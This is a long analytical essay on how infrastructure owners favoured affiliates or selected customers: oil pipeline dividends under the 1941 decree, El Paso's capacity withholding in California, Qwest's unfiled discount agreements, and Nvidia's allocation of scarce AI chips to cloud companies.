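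But the owner also had to pay for the pipeline, and part of the dividend is a fair return on that money. If the pipeline cost $10 million and the owner could have earned 8 per cent elsewhere, it gives up $800,000 a year, or 10 cents for each barrel it ships. The owner's real cost per barrel is then 22.5 cents at the lower tariff and 15 cents at the higher one. Only the part of the dividend above a fair return can be a rebate, and the Commission had the same problem separating the two in payments for refrigerator cars and elevators.

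### The decree of 1941

The government began to argue in court that such dividends were illegal rebates. The federal judge Biggs considered a claim that an oil company's pipeline company had paid it rebates disguised as dividends. The oil company had later made the pipeline one of its own departments, and the government said the rebates had continued. A rule covering only dividends would have missed this arrangement, because a department pays no dividends.

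In a larger case against 20 oil companies and 59 pipeline companies, the government claimed that a pipeline could not pay a dividend to an owner that had shipped oil through it in the same year. That rule would have left most oil companies with no reason to own pipelines, at least as separate companies. On 23 December 1941 the parties settled with a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial. The decree limited each owner's dividends to its share of 7 per cent of the pipeline's valuation.

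If the valuation in the example were $10 million, the largest legal dividend would be $700,000. The owner's net payment would be about 41 cents a barrel at a 50-cent tariff and about 71 cents at an 80-cent one, so raising the tariff would no longer reduce what the owner paid. But the rest of the profit, $2.3 million at the lower tariff, would stay in a company the owner still owned.

The Commission calculated the valuation of each pipeline using a formula that Navarro and Stauffer (1981) explain in *The Legal History and Economic Implications of Oil Pipeline Regulation*. The formula averaged the pipeline's original cost and the cost of building it again, giving more weight to whichever was larger. If a pipeline had cost $10 million and would now cost $15 million, the weights were 40 and 60 per cent, and the average was $13 million. The Commission then reduced the average for wear, so if this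 pipeline was at 80 per cent of its condition when new, its valuation would be $10.4 million.

Finally, the Commission added 6 per cent because the pipeline was a working business, which brought the figure to about $11 million, before land and working capital. Seven per cent of that is about $772,000, compared with $560,000 for seven per cent of the original cost after the same reduction for wear. Inflation therefore raised the permitted dividend even if the owners invested nothing more.

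### How borrowing weakened the cap

The decree set the limit as a share of the pipeline's whole value, including any part bought with borrowed money. In an example from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Atlantic Refining Co* (1959), two oil companies each invest $1 million in a pipeline valued at $10 million, and the pipeline company borrows the other $8 million. The 7 per cent limit allowed $700,000 a year in total, so each owner could receive $350,000, or 35 per cent of its investment. If the limit had applied only to the owners' investment, each could have received only $70,000 a year.

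The government did not argue for the lower figure until 1957, after accepting the companies' calculations for 16 years. Justice Black conceded that the government's reading might better serve the purpose of the rebate laws. He ruled against it because the words of the decree supported the companies, and a court should not rewrite a settlement that both sides had accepted.

Before the decree, oil companies had paid for their pipelines almost entirely with their own money. In 1940 the industry had more than $260 million in share capital and less than $21 million of debt. By 1976 pipeline companies had $7.69 billion of long-term debt and $2.29 billion of equity, and many had borrowed at least 90 per cent of their capital. A pipeline company that had borrowed 90 per cent could pay its owners 70 per cent a year on their investment without breaking the decree. The decree therefore rewarded borrowing,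 though it was probably not the only reason companies borrowed.

GAO concluded that the decree had failed to limit either rates or profits. In 1976, 31 of the 110 regulated pipelines earned at least 40 per cent on their owners' equity, and 11 earned more than 100 per cent. These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem, because oil companies often guaranteed their pipelines' debts and so had more at risk than their equity. Measured against all capital, including debt, oil pipelines earned an average of 11.6 per cent in the early 1970s, compared with 10.3 per cent for natural gas pipelines, though some oil pipelines may have earned much more than the average.

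Enforcement was also poor. The Justice Department had no list of the companies the decree covered, and at least six had recently failed to file their annual reports. The companies reported their dividends in April, but that year's official valuations did not appear until December or later. GAO recommended ending the decree. The department objected that, without proper rate regulation, the decree was the only limit on pipeline profits, though it admitted that the limit was high.

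The Commission could have helped independent shippers more by cutting the tariffs directly. It reviewed rates across the industry only once, in 1940, when it found the charges of 21 pipelines excessive. Between 1970 and 1977, 99.6 per cent of the 14,500 tariffs that pipelines proposed took effect unchanged. The Commission mostly waited for complaints, but the largest shippers owned the pipelines and had no reason to complain. Makholm and Olive (2023) say that regulation was ineffective from 1906 to 1978 and that oil companies kept control of their pipelines throughout.

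Navarro and Stauffer are less critical of the Commission's own method of setting rates, which used the same valuation but allowed a return of 8 per cent for crude oil and 10 per cent for refined products. They find that it gave reasonable results for most of its 40 years, largely by accident, until inflation rose in the 1970s. Their finding does not show that the Commission enforced the method, and GAO found 41 pipelines with returns above those levels in 1976.

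The owners of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline later used the decree to defend high rates. In 1977 they proposed tariffs of $6.04 to $6.44 a barrel, which they said were based on the decree's 7 per cent limit. The Commission replied that it had never used the decree to judge whether a rate was reasonable, and set temporary rates almost a quarter lower. The decree lasted until 13 December 1982, according to the *Report on Oil Pipeline Regulation* (1983).

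## El Paso's gas pipeline and its trading affiliate, 2000 to 2003

In 2000 American gas pipelines had most of the safeguards that oil pipelines had lacked. They posted their spare capacity, anyone could bid for it, and a code of conduct governed their dealings with affiliates. Still, El Paso Natural Gas, which owned the largest pipeline into California, sold a sister company more than a third of its capacity into the state for about a fifth of the maximum price. By that winter, gas in southern California cost more than twice as much as at Henry Hub in Louisiana, the main American trading point. El Paso and its opponents never agreed on how much the sale had contributed to the high prices, and in 2003 they settled for about $1.69 billion.

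### Open access to gas pipelines

Pipeline companies used to buy gas, carry it and sell it to local utilities as one package. In April 1992 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued Order 636, which made them sell transport separately. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC Order 636 nod completes gas transportation decontrol*, the aim was to give customers equal transport whether they bought their gas from the pipeline company or from someone else. Pipeline companies could still sell gas at market prices, as FERC's *Legal Resources* notes, so the order was weaker than the ban that had stopped railways from carrying their own coal.

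A customer that reserves firm capacity has the right to send a set amount of gas every day, and pays for that capacity even on days when it sends nothing. Interruptible service uses whatever capacity is left, and the pipeline can cancel it when firm customers need the space. Order 636 also let firm customers resell their capacity. They generally had to post these resales so that others could bid, even if they had already found a buyer. The price normally could not exceed the pipeline's maximum tariff, but FERC had lifted that limit for short-term resales until September 2002.

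Whoever holds pipeline capacity must also own the gas they ship. Otherwise a holder could ship other people's gas under private deals, in effect transferring capacity without anyone posting the transfer.

Order 497 of 1988 set standards of conduct for pipelines with marketing affiliates, which are sister companies that buy and sell gas. Two mattered in the El Paso case. Standard F required a pipeline that gave marketing information to its affiliate to give it to all other potential customers at the same time. Standard G required the operating staff of the two companies to work independently of each other.

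### Twenty-four small bids and one large one

In the early 1990s California had more pipeline capacity than it needed, and its utilities gave up much of what they had reserved on El Paso's pipeline. According to FERC's *Order on Contested Settlement* (2003), a 1996 settlement divided the returned capacity into three blocks. Dynegy, a gas trader, held them for two years. Enron then signed one-year contracts for them, but ended the contracts after FERC required changes. El Paso offered the blocks again in February 2000.

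A company could bid for the capacity it needed or for the whole package of about 1.2 billion cubic feet a day. El Paso compared any bid for the package with the combined value of the smaller bids, and set a minimum of $37.5 million for the 15-month contract. It received 24 smaller bids, worth $17.6 million in total. Its affiliate, El Paso Merchant Energy, made the only bid for the package and won with $38.5 million. These figures come from *Anticompetitive Implications of the El Paso Natural Gas* (2000), a report by consultants at The Brattle Group for Southern California Edison, an electric utility that opposed El Paso.

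Prices in the table are in cents per million British thermal units (MMBtu). One MMBtu is roughly a thousand cubic feet of gas, enough for a typical home in southern California for five or six days.

| Block | Number of smaller bids | Range of smaller bids | Merchant's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 7 | 0.5 to 3.5 cents | 4.0 cents |
| II | 6 | 2.0 to 5.5 cents | 6.5 cents |
| III | 11 | 3.0 to 17.5 cents | 14.1 cents |

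At least one outsider offered more for capacity in Block III than Merchant paid, but lost because El Paso compared bids for packages of blocks. Merchant's bid across all three blocks came to about 6.8 cents, compared with a maximum tariff of 35.3 cents. The Brattle Group argued that El Paso had designed the process to transfer market power to the winner. A more ordinary reason to sell the blocks together was that Block I might have been hard to sell alone, since it gave no reserved right to load gas in any particular field.

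The parent company, El Paso Corporation, was only moving the $38.5 million between subsidiaries, like a railway paying its own freight charges. The deal cost it the $17.6 million that outsiders had offered. An outside trader that expected to earn $30 million from the package could not sensibly have bid $38.5 million for it, but Merchant could, as long as the pipeline was allowed to keep the money.

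Merchant had also obtained a discount that other bidders didn't know about on Mojave, a connecting pipeline owned by the same parent. The discount made the main contract more valuable. On taped calls, a Merchant official asked for the discount and asked the other subsidiary not to tell competitors about it immediately, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State's Monopoly Charge Against Texas Energy Group Rejected* (2001).

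### Why leave a pipeline half empty?

From March to June 2000, Merchant used only 25 per cent of its new capacity. It offered to resell much of the rest, but generally on terms of a year or more and at 90 per cent or more of the maximum tariff. Merchant was thus asking at least 32 cents for capacity that had cost it 6.8 cents on average. Anyone could see the offers, but few companies accepted them.

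A company that holds enough pipeline capacity can gain by leaving some of it idle. Suppose a trader can ship 1.2 million MMBtu of gas a day and earns a margin of 20 cents on each, which is the California border price minus the gas-field price and the cost of fuel. If it ships the full amount, it makes $240,000 a day. If it ships only 800,000 MMBtu and the shortage raises the margin to 60 cents, it makes $480,000 a day.

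Merchant could create a shortage by leaving pipeline space idle only if nobody else could fill the gap. The Brattle Group found that the pipelines from Canada and the Rocky Mountains were already running close to full, so when demand rose, the extra gas had to come through El Paso. But the pipeline company had to offer other customers any space that Merchant left idle, at no more than the maximum tariff. El Paso relied heavily on this point. If the pipeline company did offer all the space, Merchant could not have created much of a shortage, although an outsider might have paid five times as much as Merchant for a less reliable service.

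In 1996 and 1997, gas cost on average 15 to 18 cents more at the border than in the San Juan field in New Mexico. The gap was 32 cents in the two years when Dynegy held the capacity, and it reached $1.01 in August 2000. Shipping at the maximum tariff would have cost about 50 cents, including fuel, so a gap of $1.01 meant that either the route was full or someone was holding back space. The Brattle Group conceded that it could not yet tell how much of the increase came from high demand.

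### The decisions of 2001 and 2002

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) complained to FERC in April 2000. FERC cleared the bidding in March 2001, finding that Merchant had not known of any discount that was unavailable to others. It reversed itself in June and ordered a hearing, as Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC agrees to hear El Paso affiliate abuse allegations* (2001) reported. The contract had expired by then.

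In his first decision, in October 2001, FERC Chief Judge Curtis Wagner found "blatant collusion" over the Mojave discount and ruled that the companies had broken Standards F and G. The parent company's chief executive, William Wise, had testified that he approved the contract between the two subsidiaries. Wagner also found that El Paso had the power to raise prices, but that the evidence did not clearly show it had used this power. De Rouffignac's *FERC judge says El Paso didn't drive up gas prices* reports that the pipeline had been full or nearly full while prices rose.

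Wagner also gave weight to Merchant's hedging. Merchant had protected itself against a fall in prices on half its capacity, and he thought a company able to control prices would not have needed to. In the example above, suppose the trader had fixed its margin at 20 cents on 600,000 MMBtu a day. If it held back 400,000 and the market margin rose to 60 cents, it would make $240,000 a day, the same as if it had filled the pipeline. If the margin rose to $1.00, it would make $320,000. Hedging therefore weakens the motive to withhold capacity but does not remove it. Merchant made $184 million on the half it had not hedged.

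The two sides also disagreed about how to count idle capacity. Joseph Kalt, a Harvard economist working for El Paso, compared part of the contract to standby airline tickets, which are hard to sell because other passengers have priority. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Natural Gas Firm's Tactics Focus of Trial*, he said Merchant had consistently used at least 90 per cent of its high-priority rights. The Brattle Group had found that only 56 per cent of Block III, the most valuable block, was used in the first four months. The experts may have been measuring different months or different rights.

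In December 2001 FERC sent the case back to Wagner to decide whether the pipeline company had offered all its capacity between November 2000 and March 2001. In September 2002 he ruled that it had failed to post all its capacity and to schedule all the capacity it did post. The Los Angeles Times' *Energy Dealings Ruled Illegal* reported his finding that El Paso had withheld an average of at least 345 million cubic feet a day. He said it had left 21 per cent of its capacity unused, neglected some routes and scheduled non-essential maintenance.

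Wagner found withholding by the pipeline company, but he thought nobody had proved that Merchant, the trader, had exercised market power. A regulator who looked only at how Merchant used its contract could have missed the withholding.

El Paso replied that it had always run the pipeline to give California as much capacity as possible. Wise objected to a judge second-guessing daily decisions that affected safety. The company pointed to restrictions that the US Department of Transportation had imposed after a pipeline failure near Carlsbad, New Mexico, in August 2000. It also suggested that Wagner had counted some capacity twice, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC judge says El Paso unit withheld natural gas supplies from California* (2002).

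### Other causes of the price rise

El Paso also blamed California. The state had encouraged its utilities to give up pipeline capacity, and customers had stored less gas in 2000 than in 1999. CPUC itself listed low storage as one of four causes of the price rise, along with El Paso's conduct, high gas prices across the country and low rainfall, which reduced hydroelectric power and forced the state to burn more gas. The Brattle Group's Paul Carpenter argued that El Paso was partly responsible for the low storage, because companies had put off buying gas, hoping prices would fall.

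Other traders also pushed prices up. FERC's staff report *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003) estimated that rapid buying and selling by the energy company Reliant had added $8.54 per MMBtu to the price in December 2000. Five large traders, including El Paso Merchant, admitted that employees had given false information to the publications that compiled gas prices.

When Merchant's contract expired on 31 May 2001, gas cost $6.32 more at the California border than in the Texas fields. A week later, after about 30 companies had taken over the capacity, the difference was less than 25 cents. The timing is strong evidence that the contract contributed to the earlier increase, but it does not show by how much. The CPUC's lawyer, arguing one side of the case, estimated that the contract cost California $3.2 billion over its last year.

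### A settlement without a ruling

By March 2003, FERC's staff had prepared an order deciding the case, but the parties had reached a settlement in principle and asked for a delay. Pat Wood, FERC's chairman, agreed. In November FERC approved the settlement with changes. Under it, El Paso would pay about $1.69 billion in various forms. FERC cancelled both of Wagner's decisions and said nobody could cite its rulings on the settlement as a precedent, so it never decided whether El Paso had broken the rules.

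The settlement also restricted El Paso's conduct for five years. Its affiliates could not sign new contracts for capacity on the pipeline, with exceptions for existing obligations. Merchant had to post any unused mainline capacity without unreasonable delay, on terms comparable to those between unrelated companies. An independent official paid by El Paso could enforce these promises, and the Californian parties could request compliance data up to four times a year.

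These terms dealt with the problem more directly than another ban on favouritism. A company barred from new contracts cannot win a rigged auction, and it is easier to check whether a company has released idle space than why it withheld it. When FERC waived a tariff rule that would have blocked some of Merchant's resales, it referred to the "long evidentiary process" needed to prove withholding by an affiliate.

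### Bidding when there is too little to go round

El Paso offered the same capacity again in early 2001, while Merchant's contract was still running. Companies asked for 14.4 billion cubic feet a day, almost 12 times the 1.22 billion available. Oil & Gas Journal reported that 30 companies won contracts at the published tariff, under rules that divided the capacity in proportion when requests exceeded it.

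This spread the capacity among many more companies but, as on full oil pipelines, it rewarded companies for requesting more than they needed. If El Paso had cut every request by the same percentage, a company that needed 50 million cubic feet a day would have had to request about 590 million. Some of the 14.4 billion cubic feet a day requested may have come from bidders who expected such a cut.

When every bidder offers the maximum price, the seller can also choose the one that will commit for longest. FERC (2020) describes a later complaint from Betelgeuse, which had bid for 64 years of capacity on El Paso at the maximum rate. Betelgeuse said its bids had the highest present value, but El Paso accepted bids for 39 years and one month. A supplier of scarce chips that capped its price and ranked customers by the length of their take-or-pay commitments would favour the developers with the most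 capital, even if its rules named no developer.

### The standards of conduct after 2003

In 2003 FERC issued Order 2004, which extended the standards for marketing affiliates to a wider group of "energy affiliates". The pipelines' trade association, INGAA (2006), objected that FERC had not justified the extension, which imposed heavy costs on gas producers, processors and local pipelines. In November 2006 the D.C. Circuit agreed that FERC's reasoning was inadequate and set aside the whole order for gas pipelines. According to Liskow's *D.C. Circuit rejects FERC order* (2007), the court found that the factual claims behind the extension did not withstand scrutiny. FERC issued interim standards in January 2007.

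The 1988 standards already covered Merchant because it was a marketing affiliate, so the ruling did not expose a gap that El Paso had used. The wider standards would have covered more companies, but El Paso's case suggested that the problem was enforcement.

Order 2004 had separated staff by which company employed them. Order 717, issued in October 2008, dropped the category of energy affiliates and went back to separating staff by the work they did. Staff who run the pipeline must work independently of staff who market gas, but a lawyer or accountant who does neither job can work for both groups. FERC's *Standards of Conduct for Transmission Providers* lists three main rules: independent functioning, a ban on passing inside information, and transparency.

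### What each rule can detect

An inspector can use job descriptions, office plans and transfer records to check whether staff are separated. Companies have to publish some of this information. AEP's *FERC Standards of Conduct for Transmission Providers*, an electric utility's compliance page, has entries for its marketing affiliates, the facilities it shares with them, its transmission staff and employees who have transferred. Such records would reveal a trader working in the pipeline's control room, but they would be less useful against an executive like Wise, who was responsible for both subsidiaries and could approve a deal between them without either team speaking to the other.

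The no-conduit rule bans pipeline staff from giving marketing staff information about the pipeline that outsiders do not have. To prove a breach, an inspector needs records of calls or messages, or at least trades that are hard to explain without the information. FERC found no violation when it first examined El Paso, but Wagner found "clear violations" after hearing more evidence, including the tapes. He might have had much less evidence if the two officials had talked in person.

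Posting deals helps competitors as well as inspectors. If El Paso had posted the Mojave discount before the bidding closed, other traders could have allowed for it in their own bids. Traders can also compare the price of a posted affiliate deal with their own. But everyone could already see that Merchant had won the capacity in 2000, and they could not tell from a list of winning bids why El Paso had chosen to compare packages or what Merchant would do with the capacity.

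None of these rules would necessarily reveal that a pipeline had failed to post all its capacity. An inspector would need daily records of how much gas the line could safely carry, how much capacity the company offered and how much gas it scheduled. Wagner's second set of hearings, on this question, produced 2,181 pages of testimony. A regulator who suspected a cloud provider of hiding idle chips would need similar operating records and engineers who could judge whether a reported fault was real.

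### The exemption for asset managers

The rule that a shipper must own its gas creates a problem for a small utility or factory that wants a specialist, called an asset manager, to manage its supply. The manager needs to hold the customer's pipeline capacity to ship its own gas to the customer. Under the ordinary resale rules, the customer might have to post the capacity for bidding, and another company could outbid the chosen manager. A ban on tying, which means making one deal conditional on another, would also stop the customer from requiring the winning bidder to supply its gas.

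FERC (2007) proposed to exempt these arrangements from both the bidding requirement and the ban on tying, and Order 712 did so in 2008. The order also exempted releases under state programmes that let retail customers choose a gas supplier. The case for the exemption is strong, because an auction that separated the capacity from the gas supply would defeat the purpose of hiring a manager.

However, the exemption lets an intermediary accumulate capacity without open bidding. If 12 utilities each gave the same manager 100 million cubic feet a day of capacity, it would control about as much as Merchant won in 2000. Unlike Merchant, it would owe gas to the utilities that supplied the capacity, so it could not leave the space idle when they needed it. The arrangement is safest when customers choose their manager freely, because a pipeline that could steer them towards its own affiliate could build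 up a position like Merchant's without holding an auction.

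## Qwest's secret wholesale agreements, 2000 to 2005

Qwest, the main local telephone company in 14 western and midwestern states, secretly gave two competitors, Eschelon and McLeodUSA, discounts on the use of its network. It did not own either company, whereas El Paso had favoured a company with the same parent, which the rules on affiliates tried to prevent. Federal law required Qwest to file its agreements with competitors with state regulators and offer the same terms to others, so it could limit the discounts to those two companies only if it did not file the agreements.

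### What the 1996 Act required

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 was meant to create competition in local telephone service, which a single company had traditionally dominated in each area. That company, the incumbent, owned the wires into homes and offices, and the Act required it to lease parts of its network to competitors on just, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms.

An incumbent and a competitor could negotiate their own terms, but the incumbent had to submit the agreement to the state's utility commission, which could reject it. *Qwest Corporation v. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission* (federal trial judge Montgomery, 2004) explains that once the commission approved an agreement, any other competitor could claim the same terms. Until 2004, the FCC's rules let a competitor take a single price or service from an agreement and leave the rest. The incumbent also couldn't reserve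 a term for companies that served a similar class of customers. This made it harder to write a condition that only one buyer could meet, as the railways had done in 1872.

In June 2000 Qwest bought US West, the old regional telephone monopoly. To encourage Qwest to open its network, the Act barred it from selling long-distance service in that region until the FCC was satisfied that competitors had fair access. Those competitors were the obvious witnesses because they knew how well the network served them.

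### Discounts in return for silence

Qwest gave Eschelon and McLeodUSA discounts of about 10 per cent on what they bought from it. It partly disguised the discounts as consulting payments or purchase commitments, much as railways had overpaid their customers' companies for switching and ice. The Minnesota commission found that, in return, the two companies stayed neutral while regulators considered Qwest's long-distance application.

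The South Dakota Public Utilities Commission's *Subject to Rule of Evidence 408, Purchase Agreement Between Qwest Communications Corp* (2003) describes two similar agreements concerning the merger with US West. McLeodUSA withdrew from the merger proceedings and received a fixed sum to settle several billing and service disputes. Covad, another competitor, dropped its opposition in return for better service on the lines it leased.

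Such a promise could be worth more to Qwest than the discount cost. Regulators rely on customers to report bad service, and the customers with the most evidence are usually the largest. Oil pipelines had escaped complaints because their largest shippers owned them. Qwest got the same result by giving customers discounts.

The sums involved were probably large. *Qwest, McLeodUSA Call Up $600 Million Deal* (King, 2000) reports that the two companies announced a deal in October 2000 that Qwest expected to bring in about $600 million over three years. A 10 per cent discount on all of that would be worth $60 million, or $20 million a year. The public could learn from the announcement roughly how much McLeodUSA planned to buy, but not what it would really pay.

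A discount of this size could also change which competitors survived. Suppose a company leases a line for $20 a month, spends $8 on other costs and charges its customer $30, leaving a profit of $2. A 10 per cent discount on the line doubles the profit to $4. The favoured company could then cut its price to $28 and still make $2, while a competitor that paid the full $20 for the line and matched that price would make nothing.

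### How the agreements came to light

The Minnesota Department of Commerce began investigating Qwest in the summer of 2001 and filed a complaint on 14 February 2002, according to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2004). An administrative law judge held hearings that year, and the Minnesota commission adopted the judge's findings on 1 November. Qwest had knowingly failed to file 12 agreements, including six with Eschelon and three with McLeodUSA. The agreements contained 26 terms that Qwest should have disclosed, and the commission counted each as a violation.

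The judge also found that Qwest had tried to keep competitors out of the merger and long-distance proceedings, to prevent the disclosure of unfavourable information about its performance, and to turn one competitor into an advocate for its positions.

Competitors outside the deals could do little about them. When South Dakota's commission asked for comments on 20 unfiled agreements, AT&T, which was a party to one of them, replied that it could not say whether they were harmful because it did not know what they contained. Qwest answered that any company could have obtained copies under a confidentiality order in the long-distance case. It argued that the lack of detailed comments showed a lack of interest, and asked the commission to close the matter. But companies seldom look for contracts they have never heard of, and a confidential copy is much less likely than a public one to attract complaints.

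### Which agreements a company has to file

Qwest said the Act did not define the agreements it had to file. In April 2002 it asked the FCC to limit the duty to a schedule of itemised charges and the related service descriptions. The FCC refused in October and ruled that an incumbent had to file any agreement that created a continuing obligation about access to its network, including leased lines and resale.

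The FCC did not require incumbents to file routine order forms or settlements that dealt only with past disputes. The exception for settlements is sensible, because a refund for last year's billing error does not affect next year's prices. However, an incumbent could reward a favoured customer by overpaying on an old claim. Of the 20 agreements in South Dakota, 12 had the word "settlement" in their titles. Some of those disputes were no doubt real, but a regulator would have to examine the original bills to know whether the payments were fair.

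Some of the Minnesota agreements covered quarterly meetings, on-site support and procedures for resolving disputes. This raised a similar question about whether service terms had to be filed. A competitor whose new customers are waiting for a connection may value a quick repair more than a small discount, so even seemingly minor service terms can matter. A rule that made cloud providers disclose their prices would also have to specify whether they must disclose support terms and delivery dates.

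### The penalty and the appeal

The Minnesota commission fined Qwest $25.95 million. It charged $10,000 a day, the legal maximum, for each of the two worst violations and $2,500 a day for each of ten others. At the combined rate of $45,000 a day, the fine was equivalent to about 577 days of all 12 violations.

The commission also ordered Qwest to compensate the competitors it had left out. Channel Futures' *Qwest Probes Don't End with Minnesota* (2003) reported that these competitors would receive discounts covering the previous 18 months, while Eschelon and McLeodUSA would get nothing more. Qwest's spokesman called the fine very excessive and said the company had agreed not to appeal against a fine of up to $5 million.

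Montgomery upheld the fine in August 2004 but cancelled the compensation. Qwest had argued, among other things, that the commission should first have asked whether other competitors were entitled to opt in to the secret terms. Montgomery disagreed, ruling that the failure to file was discriminatory in itself because it deprived competitors of the information they needed to decide whether to opt in. Under the Elkins Act, prosecutors likewise did not have to find a shipper who had paid more.

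A federal appeals court upheld both results on 1 November 2005. Lay (2005), in *Qwest Corporation v. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission*, rejected Qwest's argument that it had lacked fair notice of the rules, since the company admitted knowing that it had to file the agreements with favourable rates. Lay accepted that the commission had partly meant the fine to push Qwest into paying compensation, but found the fine lawful because the commission had considered the factors that state law required. The commission could not order compensation itself, because no Minnesota statute gave it that power and the court would not infer it from general words such as "just and reasonable".

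Other states' powers to impose fines varied even more. Channel Futures reported that Iowa could not fine a company for a first offence of this kind and that Oregon's commission would have had to ask a court to impose a fine. The Washington Utilities and Transportation Commission's *Docket Number UT-033011* (2003) shows that the commission filed a complaint against both Qwest and the competitors that had signed the agreements. The commission fined Qwest $7.8 million in February 2005, according to Good Jobs First, which tracks penalties against companies.

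### The FCC's proposed fine

In March 2004 the FCC proposed to fine Qwest $9 million for filing 46 agreements late, 34 in Minnesota and 12 in Arizona. Its chairman, Michael Powell, said this was the largest fine it had ever proposed (*Statement of Chairman Michael Powell*, 2004), but it came to less than $200,000 per agreement. Only four of the 34 Minnesota agreements had been part of the state's case, and Qwest described the Arizona ones as standard forms. The FCC was therefore mainly punishing late filing rather than the secret discounts.

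Qwest's internal records help explain the delay. In May 2002, Qwest promised state regulators that it would file all new agreements. That August, a committee of its managers discussed whether to file the old ones too. A draft of the minutes recorded that the litigation team was dealing with them, but a later draft left out this reference to the team. Qwest filed the Minnesota agreements in March 2003, within three days of applying to sell long-distance service there, and admitted that the application had influenced its decision. It filed the Arizona agreements in May 2003, when it was less worried that regulators would treat the filing as an admission of guilt.

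A company that has broken a filing rule has a reason to go on breaking it, because a late filing is evidence of the original offence. A regulator could reduce this problem by imposing much smaller penalties on companies that come forward before an investigation starts.

Qwest still won permission to sell long-distance service in Minnesota in June 2003, although three of the four state commissioners who voted had recommended against it. Qwest estimated that competitors served 26.7 per cent of the state's lines at the end of 2002 (FCC, 2003). The secret agreements had not closed the market, but this figure does not show how much business the other competitors lost to the favoured ones.

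### Why an opt-in right gives a reason to hide discounts

Suppose an incumbent sells its competitors $100 million of network access a year, of which a favoured company buys $20 million. A secret agreement to give that company a 10 per cent discount costs the incumbent $2 million a year. If the incumbent files the agreement and every competitor claims the discount, the cost rises to $10 million. The larger cost should deter an honest incumbent from favouring one competitor, but a dishonest one saves $8 million a year by not filing.

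Minnesota's daily fines would not necessarily remove that gain. At $10,000 a day, one violation costs $3.65 million a year, so the incumbent would still be $4.35 million better off even if regulators were certain to find out. Several violations would cost more, as they did for Qwest, but the total would depend on how many terms the company had hidden and for how long, not on how much other competitors had overpaid. An order to pay those competitors the missing discounts would take back the whole $8 million. Losing that remedy in court therefore seriously weakened enforcement, despite the large fine.

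Opt-in rights can also discourage price cuts that have nothing to do with favouritism. An incumbent that would offer a discount to win one customer's business may refuse if it has to give everyone else the same discount. The South Improvement Company's contract used this effect deliberately, by requiring the railway to give the company any discount it gave an outsider. An opt-in right is fairer because every customer has it, but it still makes each discount more expensive for the incumbent. This matters less where the incumbent has no serious competitor in wholesale supply, since it would have little reason to cut prices anyway.

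### From single terms to whole agreements

Incumbents objected most strongly to the rule that let competitors pick single terms. They complained that competitors were "cherry-picking", taking a benefit without the concession another company had made to get it, according to CCBJ's *Policy Issues Alert! FCC Adopts All-Or-Nothing Rule To Replace Pick-And-Choose Rule* (2004). A lower court had struck down the rule in the 1990s because it would deter voluntary agreements, but the U.S. Supreme Court restored it in 1999.

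Suppose the favoured company in the example earns its $2 million discount by using a new ordering system that saves the incumbent $3 million a year, so both sides gain. If the other competitors can take the discount without using the system, the incumbent will not make the deal, because it would pay $10 million to save $3 million. The old rule partly met this objection by letting an incumbent insist that a competitor also accept any terms legitimately related to the one it wanted, though the two sides could still argue about which terms were related.

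In July 2004 the FCC adopted an all-or-nothing rule that required competitors to take an entire agreement or none of it. The FCC (2004) expected this to encourage give and take, shorten negotiations and still protect competitors against discrimination. Abernathy (2004) added that Congress had wanted access to depend mainly on negotiation. Adelstein (2004), who dissented in part, called the opt-in right a valuable tool against discrimination and noted that the Supreme Court had found the old reading of the law the "most readily apparent" one. Several carriers challenged the new rule in a federal appeals court (Nelson, 2006), but it survived.

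The old rule had not stopped companies from making agreements. Qwest told South Dakota's regulators in May 2002 that it had filed more than 3,200 agreements and amendments since the Act passed. Many of these may have been copies or standard forms, so the number does not show how many useful bargains the rule prevented, but it suggests that the FCC needed better evidence than the incumbents' complaints.

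The all-or-nothing rule also makes it easier to design an agreement that nobody else will want. An incumbent could offer a 10 per cent discount to any competitor that buys at least $15 million of access a year. The favoured company already meets the minimum because it buys $20 million, but a company that buys $5 million would have to triple its purchases. The smaller company could at least have argued under the old rule that the minimum had no real connection with the discount, but now it must rely on the state commission to reject the agreement.

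If Qwest had filed its agreements in full, the promises to stay neutral would have caused a worse problem. Under the all-or-nothing rule, any competitor that wanted the discount would have had to stay neutral too. Opting in would have given Qwest more customers bound to neutrality, unless the commission had refused to approve the promise.

For computing power, opting in would work better for prices than for priority. In the earlier invented example, Birch could use an opt-in right to claim Alder's price of $2.40 per chip-hour. But if Alder's contract gave Alder first claim on all the supplier's chips, Birch could not also have first claim on them. The supplier would have to divide the chips, and a right to copy Alder's contract would not determine how.

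## Nvidia and the clouds that rent out its chips, 2023 to 2026

Nvidia sells AI chips to cloud companies under private contracts. Unlike Qwest with its wholesale agreements, it does not have to file these contracts with regulators or let other competitors claim the same terms. It also owns shares in some of these clouds and guarantees some of their rents. In July 2026 it announced a programme that promises clouds a minimum income in return for a share of what they earn above that minimum. According to the Wall Street Journal, Nvidia told some of these clouds to rent only to customers it had approved. Nvidia says the programme gives more developers access to computing power.

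### How Nvidia divides its chips

Nvidia does not appear to have published a rule for dividing scarce chips among its customers. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (26 August 2026), Kress said that customers' forecasts pointed to sales doubling in the next financial year, but that shortages would limit growth to about 70 per cent. At constant prices, customers who bought 100 chips this year would want 200 next year and get about 170, so Nvidia would have to refuse or delay about 15 per cent of what they wanted. Kress expected supply to stay short until at least January 2028, though Nvidia raised the sales forecast in November.

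Nvidia's sales figures show little about which customers have to wait for chips. Between August and October 2026, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products, or 56 per cent of the total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses bought the remaining $47.5 billion. This split does not show who uses the chips, because hyperscalers also rent capacity from neoclouds, and it does not show how much each customer ordered. If one cloud ordered 50,000 chips and another ordered 100,000, but each received 50,000, an outsider who saw only the deliveries would think Nvidia had treated them alike.

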